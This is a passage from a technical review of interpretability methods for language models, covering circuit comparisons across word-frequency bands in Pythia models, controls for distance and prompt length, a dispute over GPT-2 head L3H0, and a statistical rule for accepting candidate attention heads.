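The original and corrupted prompts are thus matched for rarity, and $T$ occurs once in each, at the same position. But the tokens $S_1$ to $S_5$ occur twice in the original prompt and only once in the corrupted one, so a connection that only signals that some token has repeated could survive the search. Repeating the five tokens in a different order in the corrupted prompt would match the prompts for both rarity and count.

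### Circuits that differ but work alike

Running ACDC on three separate samples for each combination of the five conditions and five models produced 75 circuits. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more of their connections than two circuits from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. At first, the models therefore seemed to have different circuits for different bands.

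The overlap columns in the table give the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either. The other columns come from a test of whether the differences between circuits matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that occurred in all five conditions, added connections specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

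| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain, own band | Gain, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

On other frequency bands, the gain from the added connections was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the band they came from. If the connections did something special for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. Adding the same number of random connections gained at most 0.03.

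The paper doesn't make it entirely clear which connections this test added. It describes them as the ones found in a single condition, but the gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the connections common to all conditions and the full circuit. Elsewhere it reports that connections found in a single condition contribute almost nothing, so the test may have added everything outside the common set. Even then, the result would count against specialised circuits, because a complete circuit from one band would work nearly as well on the others.

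In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions retain only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, so they do not form a working circuit by themselves. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between the common set and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters.

Much of the variation came from ACDC itself. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet circuits from different samples of a band were almost equally accurate on each other's prompts. When a model has several routes to the same answer, small differences between prompts can change which of them ACDC keeps. A comparison between bands therefore needs a baseline from repeated searches within one band. Two searches of the same band overlap by only 0.39, so an overlap of 0.37 between two bands is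 not strong evidence of separate circuits.

Heads that attend to the start token or spread their attention widely appeared especially often among the connections found in only one condition. A researcher making a less careful comparison could have labelled some of them as heads for rare words. Most heads with high induction scores belonged to the common set, including all of them in Pythia-1b and seven of eight in Pythia-410m.

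Comparing heads alone can also hide missing connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of every component in the common set, the set's accuracy rose from 0.12–0.62 to 0.51–0.99, depending on the model. So a list of heads may look like a nearly complete circuit even when the connections ACDC selected are not enough to do the task.

They also tested the bands without using the extracted circuits, by replacing the model's internal vector at the last position with one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

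The one real effect of frequency was that the models reached their final answer later for rare words. Converting the vectors at intermediate layers into predictions showed that this happened about 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common words. A researcher who examined a single layer could mistake this delay for a separate mechanism.

### Could the tests have found a difference?

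Finding no specialised circuits means little if the tests could not have detected them. To check whether their tests could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task that required two different methods. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the final token, or ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the final token in a memorised table.

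In six of the seven models that learned both rules, removing attention heads from the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the feed-forward layers there had the opposite effect. This confirmed, before the search for circuits began, that the two rules used different parts of the model.

The search then found the difference in all six. The average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help on the other. This shows that the method can detect a clear division between copying and memory in a small model, but it is weaker evidence that the method would detect two similar copying mechanisms in a large pretrained one.

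The tests also had limited power. An advantage on a circuit's own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the tests to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They did detect an advantage in all five models, ranging from 1.6 to 2.9 points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the way they disabled connections, since it disappeared when they set the signals to zero instead of replacing them. But setting signals to zero also reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, so any advantage there would have been hard to detect. When they used average signals, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but in the three largest it was 4.8 to 6.9 points, more than in the original test. A circuit's own band may therefore still have a small advantage.

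They treated each connection as either present or absent at every position, so they could have missed circuits that use the same connection at different positions. They also did not look for specialised features within a component.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, in which the models chose between "is" and "are", found the same broad transfer between bands. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger in that study, so the difference in size may be specific to the copying task.

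## Distance and prompt length as causes of false positives

Two prompts can repeat the same tokens equally often and still differ in length and in the distance between copies. Either difference can change a head's attention. The standard search keeps the distance constant, and researchers who vary it can easily change the length by accident.

### Heads that count positions

A head can get a perfect successor score on an exact repeat of a block of $n$ tokens by always attending $n-1$ positions back. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which many models use to represent word order, make it easy for a head to attend at a fixed distance. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention weight depends directly on the distance between the query and the key.

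In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) measured how well this shortcut predicts repeated tokens. They had modified attention so that each query and key also carries some information about the previous position, which lets a single layer do induction. To test whether trained models do induction this way, they trained 192 small models on 128-token sequences, each containing a random block and one repeat of it. With a constant block length, copying the token from a fixed distance back would predict every repeated token correctly, so they drew the length at random from 24 to 48 and put the block at a random position. Copying from the best fixed distance then predicted 6.5% of the repeated tokens correctly, compared with 0.8% for guessing.

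The low figure is expected because the longest of the 25 possible lengths accounts for 48 of every 900 repeated tokens, or 5.3%. Chance matches in the other sequences add a little under one percentage point.

Models without the modification got over 99% right, so they must have compared tokens. They probably compared more than one at a time. Maitra and colleagues drew the tokens in each block with replacement from a vocabulary of only 128, so in a block of 36 about a quarter of the tokens also occur elsewhere in it. Matching a single token would often have left two possible successors. Drawing the tokens without replacement, which they suggest as an improvement, would remove this ambiguity.

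Maitra and colleagues don't base their conclusions on where heads attend, even with random lengths. One reason they give is that a fixed-distance head could still score highly. This is hard to reconcile with their design, because they measured attention at each sequence's own distance, and a fixed-distance head would average only about 5% over many sequences. A better reason is that a high score doesn't show how a head found its target. In the modified models, a first-layer head can do what normally takes two layers, and its attention looks the same.

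They relied on two other tests. In the first, they tried to predict the next token from the model's vectors after the first layer. This worked 0.9% of the time without the modification, about the same as guessing, and 76% of the time on average at the stronger settings. In the second, they switched the modification off in the first layer only. In models with up to eight layers, this reduced accuracy almost as much as switching it off everywhere.

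How much the shortcut matters depends on the model. Training on repeats of a single length rewards learning it. A head that attends exactly 49 positions back would be of little use in a model trained on ordinary text, and a search is unlikely to hit on that distance by chance. The risk is greater at short distances, since every previous-token head is a fixed-distance head, and most of the important heads that Pomerants and colleagues found in a protein model attended a fixed number of positions away.

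### Varying the spacing without changing the length

A shuffled repeat reveals a fixed-distance head, but it also lowers the score of a head that needs a longer match, such as L5H1 in GPT-2 small. Changing the distance between two intact copies distinguishes the two kinds of head. This change preserves the order of the tokens, so L5H1 should keep its score.

Researchers can change the spacing by changing the length of the block or by putting filler between the copies. A longer block adds distinct tokens and makes the whole prompt longer, and so does filler. To change the distance alone, they can use the same amount of filler in every prompt and move some of it from before the first copy to between the copies:

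| Prompt | Position of the first B | Distance from the second A to the first B |
|---|---|---|
| w x y z A B C A B C | 6 | 2 |
| w x A B C y z A B C | 4 | 4 |
| A B C w x y z A B C | 2 | 6 |

The positions assume a start token at position 0. All three prompts have the same length and the same tokens, and only the first copy moves. An induction head attends from the second A to the first B in every prompt, while a head that always attends two positions back does so only in the first prompt.

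With $b$ filler tokens before the first copy and $g$ between the copies, the successor score is

$$S_g = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s=1}^{n-1} a_{\,b+n+g+s,\;b+s+1}$$

where $b+g$ is the same in every prompt. Code written for adjacent copies would look $g$ places too far to the right. If a study uses $K$ different gaps equally often, a fixed-distance head can average at most $1/K$.

Researchers should report the score separately for each gap, because some heads match tokens but favour nearby ones. These heads' scores decline gradually as the gap grows, whereas a fixed-distance head's score is high at one gap and near zero at the others. A lag profile shows the difference more directly: when the gap grows by three tokens, a fixed-distance head's peak moves three places to the right of the successor, while a matching head's peak doesn't move.

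Prompt length has to stay constant because every extra token competes for a share of the head's attention. Suppose a head gives its target a raw score 5 higher than every other position. With $T$ positions available, the target receives

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + T - 1}$$

of the attention, which is 0.89 for 20 positions, 0.43 for 200 and 0.13 for 1,000. The head matches equally well in all three cases, but a cut-off of 0.5 would accept it only in the first.

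A score that adds up attention over many positions has the opposite problem, because it rises as the list gets longer. Imagine a head that gives one resting place 100 times as much weight as each token in a list. A list of 5 tokens gets 0.05 of its attention, a list of 20 gets 0.17, and a list of 180 gets 0.64. With a cut-off of 0.1, the head would seem to start responding to the list between 5 and 20 tokens, although it matches nothing.

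### L3H0 and the search for repeated words

Prompt length is central to a disagreement about L3H0, a head in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues classed it as a duplicate-token head. In the preprint *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) initially described it as a head that checks whether the current token has appeared before, but withdrew that description after a control experiment.

The preprint compares such heads to Bloom filters, which are compact records of which items belong to a set. A Bloom filter has $m$ bits, all off at the start, and $k$ functions that each assign an item to a bit. Storing an item turns on its bits, and a later check answers yes if all of the item's bits are on. The filter never misses a stored item, but it gives a false alarm when other items happen to have turned on the same bits. After storing $n$ items, its false-alarm rate is approximately

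$$p = \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

Balogh calls these errors false positives. They are a head's mistakes about tokens, though, not a researcher's mistakes about heads.

To find the heads, Balogh wrote 100 sets of three sentences. In the first sentence of each set, a word occurs twice, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". The second has the same structure but no repeated content word, and the third replaces the repeated word with a synonym, such as "physician". A head's selectivity is its average attention from a repeated word to the first occurrence, divided by its average attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. A head was a candidate if its selectivity was above 3, its average attention to the first occurrence was above 0.05, and that attention was below 0.01 for fewer than 10% of repeated words.

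Four of the model's 144 heads passed:

| Head | Attention to first occurrence | Selectivity | Attention from synonym, relative to exact repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 146× | 0.08 |
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 74× | 0.01 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 53× | 0.29 |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 51× | 0.25 |

For all four heads, the p-value for the difference between repeated words and the baseline was below $10^{-20}$, far below the threshold of about 0.0003 after correction for testing 144 heads. But Balogh later concluded that one of the four didn't belong.

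A p-value that small rules out chance as the reason the head attends more to the first "doctor" than to a random earlier position, but it doesn't show what the head is responding to. A head that attends selectively to anything gives most earlier positions in a sentence very little attention. The first "doctor" is the subject of the previous clause and is also six tokens back, so a head that attends to either of those would easily pass the test. More sentences would have made the p-value smaller without ruling out either explanation.

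The synonym sentences are a much better baseline because "physician" is in the same position as the second "doctor". A head that responded only to position or grammar would attend to the first "doctor" equally in both sentences. L3H0's attention fell to a quarter when "physician" replaced the second "doctor", so most of its response depends on the word itself. By this measure, L3H0 separates repeats from synonyms slightly better than L1H11, which Balogh kept.

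### The rerun at a fixed length

If a head works like a Bloom filter, it should give more false alarms as the number of distinct tokens in the prompt grows. Balogh tested this by adding distinct tokens and measuring how often a head responded to a new one. L3H0's responses fitted the Bloom filter formula closely ($R^2 = 0.99$), with $m = 59$ and $k = 2.16$. According to the fitted curve, its false-alarm rate rose from about 2% with 5 distinct tokens to over 99% with 180. But the prompts also became longer, so the increase could have come from either the number of distinct tokens or the prompt length.

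For the rerun, Balogh kept every prompt at 200 tokens. Each prompt contained between 5 and 180 distinct tokens, five new tokens to test, and padding in the remaining positions. The table gives the false-alarm rates.

| Distinct tokens | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 | Control heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
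| 100 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

L3H0 now responded to every new token, even when the prompt contained few distinct tokens. Three ordinary heads that Balogh used as controls did the same. Balogh concluded that L3H0 attends to everything earlier in the prompt, reclassified it as a "general prefix-attention head", and attributed the original curve to prompt length.

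Separating the two variables was the right control, but a second rerun casts doubt on the explanation based on length. Balogh kept 50 distinct tokens and varied the length from 55 to 200, and L3H0's rate stayed at 100%. If length had produced the original curve, the rate should have changed. The original curve also gives a rate of about 69% at 50 distinct tokens, well below the 100% found in both reruns, so something else about the prompts or the scoring may have changed between the experiments. Because the rates in both reruns were already at 100%, neither rerun could have detected an effect that raised the rate.

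Balogh also argues that with 5 distinct tokens "even a 5-bit Bloom filter" would have a false-alarm rate below 50%. This contradicts the preprint's results for L1H11, which has a fitted capacity of about 5 bits and a measured rate of 62.7%. It also contradicts the formula, which for $m = n = 5$ becomes $(1-e^{-k})^k$ and has a minimum of 61.8% at $k = \ln 2$. Getting below 50% would take at least 8 bits. L3H0's rate of 100% is still much higher than 62%, so correcting the error reduces the difference but doesn't make L3H0 look like a 5-bit filter.

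L1H11's perfect fit ($R^2 = 1.0$) is weak evidence for the formula, because three of the head's five rates are 100%, which leaves two informative points to fit two adjustable parameters.

### What counted as a false alarm

The 100% rate depends on what Balogh counted as a response. Balogh's preprint defines this fully only for a related analysis, in which a head counts as a false alarm if its total attention to the prefix (the earlier part of the prompt) exceeds 0.1. For the fixed-length experiment, Balogh mentions the same cut-off but doesn't specify that it applies to total attention.

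If the criterion was the same, the experiment can't distinguish a head that attends to everything from one that attends by default to a token in the prefix. Some heads default to the start token when nothing matches, and Yamagiwa and colleagues cite several papers on excessive attention to the first token. The table shows what three idealised heads would do at the end of a 200-token prompt, assuming the first token counts as prefix.

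| Head | Attention to the earlier copy, if there is one | Attention to the first token, if there is no copy | Attention to the rest of the prefix, if there is no copy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, rests on the first token | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token, rests on the current token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Even attention | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 100% |

The first two heads detect repeats equally well, but one has a rate of 100% and the other 0%. The first and third heads have the same rate even though they behave completely differently.

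The control heads, L5H5, L7H10 and L6H9, support this reading. They were the three highest-scoring heads in the corrected successor ranking for GPT-2 small. All three attend very selectively when a sequence repeats, so their 100% rate is very unlikely to mean that they attend to everything. More likely, they were attending to an early token because they had nothing to match.

Where a head attends when there is no match could also explain why L0H1 and L0H5 did so well. Both are in the model's first layer, where a head that matches identical tokens will also match the current token to itself. If they attend to the current token when there is no earlier copy, almost none of their attention goes to the prefix. The experiment may therefore have sorted the heads by where they attend when there is no earlier match.

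If the cut-off applied to single positions instead, Balogh's explanation would have a different problem, because a head that spread its attention over 200 tokens would give each of them about 0.005, far below 0.1. A rate of 100% would then mean that the head concentrated on at least one position every time.

### Evidence for and against the new label

Several of Balogh's other measurements conflict with the description of L3H0 as unselective. In the three-sentence test, L3H0 gave a random earlier position an average attention of 0.005, but a head attending evenly would give each position in such short sentences about 0.1. Evenly spread attention also can't produce a selectivity of 51, because the first occurrence would get about as much attention as any other token.

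In a further experiment, Balogh replaced the second occurrence of a word with words of varying similarity to it, measured by the cosine between the two words' input vectors (1 means that the vectors point in the same direction). L3H0 gave false alarms for 59% of the words at a similarity of 0.9 and for none at 0.4. The sentences were otherwise the same, so a head that attended to everything should have responded in both cases. Balogh acknowledges this result and suggests that L3H0 combines broad attention with some sensitivity to the word.

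The pattern also holds on Wikipedia text, where copies occur at many distances. L3H0 attended 15 times as strongly to repeated tokens as to unrepeated ones, compared with an average of 0.6 times for control heads from the same layers. This counts against a fixed-distance explanation, although repeated tokens in ordinary text tend to be more common words.

The analysis that does state the total-attention criterion tested 600 new tokens on the four original candidates, and 19.7% of the tokens triggered none of them. So L3H0, one of the four, must have put less than 0.1 of its attention on the prefix for at least those tokens. That can't be true of a head that always attends to everything. It also conflicts with the idea that L3H0 attends to the first token by default, unless the two analyses counted different positions as the prefix.

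The best evidence for reclassifying L3H0 is that Balogh ranks it 50th of 144 heads by duplicate-token score. The three heads that kept their label ranked first, second and fourth. But when Wang and colleagues tested heads on repeated random tokens, two of their three duplicate-token heads ranked in the top three. L0H10 didn't stand out in that test, so L3H0 must have been one of the two. Balogh cites the same procedure but doesn't give enough detail to explain why L3H0 ranked so much lower.

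Two other papers treat L3H0 as a duplicate-token head, with different degrees of independence. Yamagiwa and colleagues started from the labels in the earlier work, recomputed the scores, and replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which had the highest score. So they were willing to change a label, but they kept the inherited label for L3H0 and don't discuss it separately.

Cao and colleagues link one component of L3H0's output to repeated names and tokens, and a component of this head also ranked first on their permuted-repeat probe. The component is among the strongest inputs to parts of L8H6, an S-inhibition head, that respond more strongly to a name when it occurs again. An unselective head would be an unlikely source of this signal. However, they determine whether the component is active partly from the model's vector after the whole attention layer, which already contains information from the duplicate-token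 heads in layer 0. Activity at repeated tokens therefore doesn't prove that L3H0 attended to the earlier copies.

On balance, the evidence favours the older label. The 100% rate has a plausible explanation other than broad attention. The large difference between exact repeats and unrelated words is hard to explain without some form of token matching. The ranking of 50th is still unexplained, and L3H0 could behave differently on long prompts than on short sentences.

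### A measurement that could settle the dispute

The dispute exists because the false-alarm rate reduces a whole row of attention weights to a yes or no. To settle it, researchers could record L3H0's full row on pairs of 200-token prompts that differ only in one earlier token. That token would match the prompt's last token in one version and be an unrelated word of similar frequency in the other, with the distance to it unchanged.

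They would then divide the attention from the last token into four parts: the position that differs between the versions, the first token, the current token and everything else. Repeating the measurement with the earlier token 10, 50, 100 and 150 positions back would test the effect of distance without changing the prompt length.

A duplicate-token head should attend much more to the critical position when the token there matches, whatever the distance. Without a match, that attention should move to the first token or the current one. A general prefix-attention head should attend to the critical position about as much as to its neighbours in both versions, with most of its attention spread over the rest of the prompt. L3H0 may do some of each. If so, the four parts would show how much of its attention depends on the match.

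The answer matters beyond this one head, because Balogh reports 34 more membership-testing heads in three other models but describes the fixed-length control only for GPT-2 small. If L3H0 was a mistake, the same test may have wrongly accepted other heads. The measurement would take little computing time, since Balogh has published the code and stimuli, and all the experiments in the preprint took about two hours in total on a small desktop computer.

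## How a candidate head should separate positives from controls

The controls on L3H0 conflicted. The synonym sentences suggested that the head matches words, but Balogh concluded from the fixed-length prompts that it attends to everything. Researchers who run several controls should expect such conflicts and decide beforehand how to combine the results. There is no standard protocol for this, so the rule below is a recommendation. It applies ordinary statistics to the kinds of control that published studies have used.

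### A recommended rule

1. Write down the hypothesis, the position to score, and the score that the head should get on each control. Take the hypothesis that a head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, at any distance. On a shuffled repeat, it predicts that only the fixed-position score will fall, so that score serves as the control.
2. Build matched pairs in each family of controls (shuffled repeats, distractor repeats, frequency-matched prompts, and prompts that control for distance and length). The two prompts in a pair should have the same length and the same scored positions.
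3. Choose candidate heads on one set of prompts and test them on another.
4. For each candidate and each family, average the difference between the positive score and the control score.
5. Accept the head only if this difference exceeds a margin in every family, after allowing for sampling error.

Let $s_h(p)$ be the score of head $h$ on prompt $p$, and let $p_{f,i}$ and $c_{f,i}$ be the positive and control prompts of pair $i$ in family $f$. The difference for that pair is

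$$d_{h,f,i} = s_h(p_{f,i}) - s_h(c_{f,i})$$

and the head passes if

$$\min_f \left( \bar{d}_{h,f} - z\,\frac{\hat\sigma_{h,f}}{\sqrt{N_f}} \right) > \delta$$

Here $\bar{d}_{h,f}$ is the average difference over the $N_f$ pairs in the family, $\hat\sigma_{h,f}$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\delta$ is the margin. The multiplier $z$ sets the allowance for sampling error and is 1.64 for a one-sided test of a single head at the 5% level.

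With 200 pairs, an average difference of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the expression in brackets is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23, which exceeds a margin of 0.2. Each pair counts once, however many tokens it contains. Scores from the same prompt are not independent, so researchers should average them before calculating the standard deviation.

Without a margin, a head whose attention changed by only 0.001 would pass the test in a large enough experiment. The size of the margin has to be judged, not calculated. Because attention shares shrink as prompts get longer, a margin chosen for one prompt length doesn't carry over to another.

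Each family also needs many different tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) use a tool they built at Anthropic to inspect an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that seems to link places that don't belong together. In a passage about Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on one earlier word. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", this fell to 0.08, as their hypothesis predicted. But when they tried the other 51 African countries in the same position, the median was 0.27. The difference from Zambia was therefore 0.79 for Ivory Coast but only 0.19 for the median country.

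Using separate prompts to choose and test a head prevents another error, which is mistaking sampling error for a response to the structure. Suppose none of 144 heads responds to the structure, and each measured difference has a standard error of 0.02. The highest of the 144 differences will still be about 0.05 on average, purely because it is the highest. On new prompts, the same head's expected difference is zero.

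The new prompts should differ from the first set in more than their random sampling. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* classifies the heads of a small GPT-2-style model from one query position, the last in the prompt, and repeats the classification at four others. Only 11 of the 14 heads labelled as attending to the current token kept that label at all five positions, and only seven of the nine previous-token heads kept theirs. Testing a second set of prompts with the query in the same position would not have revealed these changes.

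### Many families, many heads

A researcher who runs four tests at the 5% level would normally worry that one will succeed by luck. If passing any one of four independent tests were enough, a head with no real effect would have an 18.5% chance of passing. The rule requires a head to pass all four, so luck has less room to operate. Take the worst case, a head that separates the prompts easily in three families but not in the fourth. It can pass only if the test in that fourth family gives the wrong answer, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding more families can't increase that chance, so no correction is necessary. (Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.)

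Requiring a head to pass all four families increases false negatives. If a real head has a 90% chance of passing each family, and the results are independent, it has only a 66% chance of passing all four. To raise that to 90%, it needs about a 97% chance of passing each family, which usually means using more prompts.

Testing many heads requires a correction, because any of them could pass by luck. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads fits the hypothesis and each has a 5% chance of passing, the expected number of false positives is $144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$. The real number will often be lower, since most heads fall well short of the margin or fail in several families, but nobody knows this beforehand. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each head must pass at the level $0.05/144 = 0.00035$. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. In the formula,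 $z$ rises from 1.64 to 3.39. The head with an average difference of 0.25 would still pass, but barely, with a lower bound of 0.202.

Choosing candidates on separate prompts allows a less strict correction, because fewer heads are tested. If ten heads are tested, the level for each is $0.05/10 = 0.005$ and $z$ is 2.58. This works only if the test prompts played no part in the choice.

The count of tests should include every hypothesis tried. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, screened three models for four attention patterns that might explain the task with Mary and John, and acknowledges that trying many screens until one works could look like "a fishing expedition". Xu responded by comparing the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers in an ablation test. When heads are chosen by attention, four hypotheses and 144 heads make 576 tests, which lowers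 the Bonferroni level to 0.00009. Hypotheses add to the count, unlike control families, because success on any one hypothesis would count as a finding.

### Difference, ratio and AUROC

The rule subtracts the control score from the positive score. Researchers also divide one by the other, or use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive prompt outscores a randomly chosen control:

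$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-)$$

A value of 0.5 means that the scores don't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and 1 means that every positive prompt outscores every control.

These measures can rank the same heads in opposite orders. A head that puts 0.02 of its attention on the target in positive prompts and 0.0002 in controls has a ratio of 100 and a difference of about 0.02. Another head with scores of 0.80 and 0.20 has a lower ratio, 4, but a larger difference, 0.60. The first head puts 98% of its attention elsewhere even when the structure is present, so whatever it does with the remaining 2% is unlikely to be its main function. Its AUROC could still be 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

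Ratios also become unstable when the control score is close to zero. If the control score fell from 0.0002 to 0.0001, the ratio would double to 200, though hardly any attention had moved. In an extreme case, ratios for the early training checkpoints of Pythia 1B were undefined because the baseline attention was too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, so Xu (2026) had to use 32-bit numbers for them in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*.

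AUROC can understate how well a head separates matched pairs, because it compares every positive with every control, regardless of pairing. Suppose a head responds more strongly to some words than to others, and three pairs of positive and control prompts score 0.9 and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.3 and 0.1. The positive prompt scores 0.2 higher than its control in every pair, but positives score higher in only six of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67.

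For these reasons the difference is the best basis for a decision about attention. A ratio is a useful supplement if it is combined with a minimum amount of attention. For example, Xu's screen for S-inhibition heads requires a head to attend at least twice as much to the repeated name as to the correct one, and to put at least 0.1 of its attention on the repeated name. A head with scores of 0.02 and 0.0002 would satisfy only the first condition.

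### Five invented heads

The table applies the rule to five invented heads. The hypothesis is one-token induction at any distance, the margin is 0.2, and every prompt has 256 tokens. Each cell gives the attention to the target position in positive prompts, then in controls. In the distance family, the earlier copy is 200 tokens back, and the controls replace it with an unrelated word. In the other families, the copy is much closer.

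| Head | Shuffled | Distractor | Frequency-matched | Distance | Average difference | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82, 0.02 | 0.74, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.70, 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.78, 0.02 | 0.70, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.04 | 0.14, 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.42, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.01 | 0.41, 0.40 | 0.38, 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
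| 5 | 0.02, 0.0002 | 0.02, 0.0002 | 0.02, 0.0002 | 0.02, 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The positive prompts in the shuffled family are ordinary intact repeats, so a standard search would rank Head 2 first. Head 2 always attends the same number of positions back, so shuffling the second copy doesn't change where it attends.

Heads 3 and 4 show why the rule doesn't use an average. Both have an average difference above 0.2. But Head 3 finds earlier copies only when they are nearby, which contradicts the hypothesis's claim about distance. Head 4 divides its attention between the two tokens after the earlier copy. In the frequency-matched controls, the target B comes two places after A (as in A C B), so it receives as much attention as in the positives. The other three families don't move B to that position, so they can't reveal the problem.

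Head 5 has a ratio of about 100 in every family, and the rule rejects it because so little of its attention is involved.

Only Head 1 passes. With 200 pairs per family, a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correction for five heads, allowing for sampling error would lower its smallest difference by about 0.04, to 0.64. The table covers only attention, so Head 1 could still be a copy-suppressing head.

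Head 2 fails with a high control score, which is direct evidence for a rival explanation. Head 3 also fails, but it might pass a test of a narrower hypothesis that covers only nearby copies. That hypothesis came from these results, so it needs to be tested on new prompts.

### Xu's screen and its uniform baseline

The screen in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which Xu also wrote, has explicit thresholds, but it compares heads with a calculated baseline instead of a control prompt. The test prompts are 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each consists of filler, a random pair A B, more filler and a second A, and the induction score is the attention from the second A to B. The ratio of this score to uniform attention, which Xu calls selectivity, is

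$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{1/(T-k)} = a\,(T-k)$$

where $a$ is the attention to the target positions, $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. Besides the cut-off of 30 for assigning a head to a class, Xu requires 50 for membership of the induction circuit and 100 for the previous-token circuit.

Because the ratio depends on the length of the prompt, the same threshold can be lenient or impossible. With one target position, the attention that a head needs is the threshold divided by $T-1$:

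| Tokens in prompt | 30× | 50× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.97 | impossible | impossible |
| 64 | 0.48 | 0.79 | impossible |
| 256 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

No head can reach 50× on a prompt of 50 or fewer tokens, because it would need 100% or more of its attention. On a 256-token prompt, a head can reach 50× with 20% of its attention.

These figures follow from the formula as printed, but the paper's results don't fit it. With 256 tokens and one target, selectivity can't exceed 255, yet the paper reports 681 for an induction head and 27,776 for a previous-token head. The code must have divided by something else, probably each head's actual attention to other positions, as in a separate experiment in the paper.

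A measured baseline changes what the threshold means. Suppose the baseline is the average attention to every position except the target and the start token. A head that puts 0.20 on the target and spreads the rest evenly has a target-to-baseline ratio of about 64. A second head that also puts 0.20 on the target, but puts 0.79 on the start token and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the other positions, has a ratio of about 5,000. The ratios differ only because the heads distribute the rest of their attention differently.

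Xu calibrated the 50× threshold on Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it reduced accuracy on the induction prompts to zero. This shows that the threshold is low enough to include the heads required for these prompts, but it can't rule out that the threshold also includes unnecessary heads, because removing those as well would still leave accuracy at zero.

To estimate how large a ratio can arise without any real preference for the successor, Xu also measured selectivity for random target positions, with 500 draws for each model. A ratio of 2 was above the 99th percentile of this null distribution in every model checked, so a threshold of 50× is very strict by this standard. The share of heads whose induction selectivity exceeded the 99th percentile ranged from 4.7% in OLMo 1B to 27.3% in OLMoE 1B-7B, two open models of similar active size.

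But the uniform baseline and the random targets both keep the prompt the same and compare the successor with other positions in it, so neither is a control prompt. They can show that a head prefers the successor's position, but not that it does so because A has returned. Most heads that strongly prefer the scored position for some other reason would also beat both baselines, such as a head that favours the token B, or one that attends a fixed distance back when that distance happens to be right.

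Xu's later screens for the task with Mary and John use a better comparison. They divide a head's attention to one name by its attention to the other, so a head that attends to all names equally gets a ratio near 1. Both measurements still come from positive prompts.

The original screen would become a controlled test if it also included prompts in which a new token of similar frequency replaces the final A. Each altered prompt has the same length as its original, so dividing both scores by the uniform share would only change the units.

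### Control tasks and the history of selectivity

In research on language models, subtracting a control score goes back at least to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). The paper studies probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. A probe with high accuracy may have found the property in the vectors, or it may have identified each word and memorised its label.

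Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help in predicting these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

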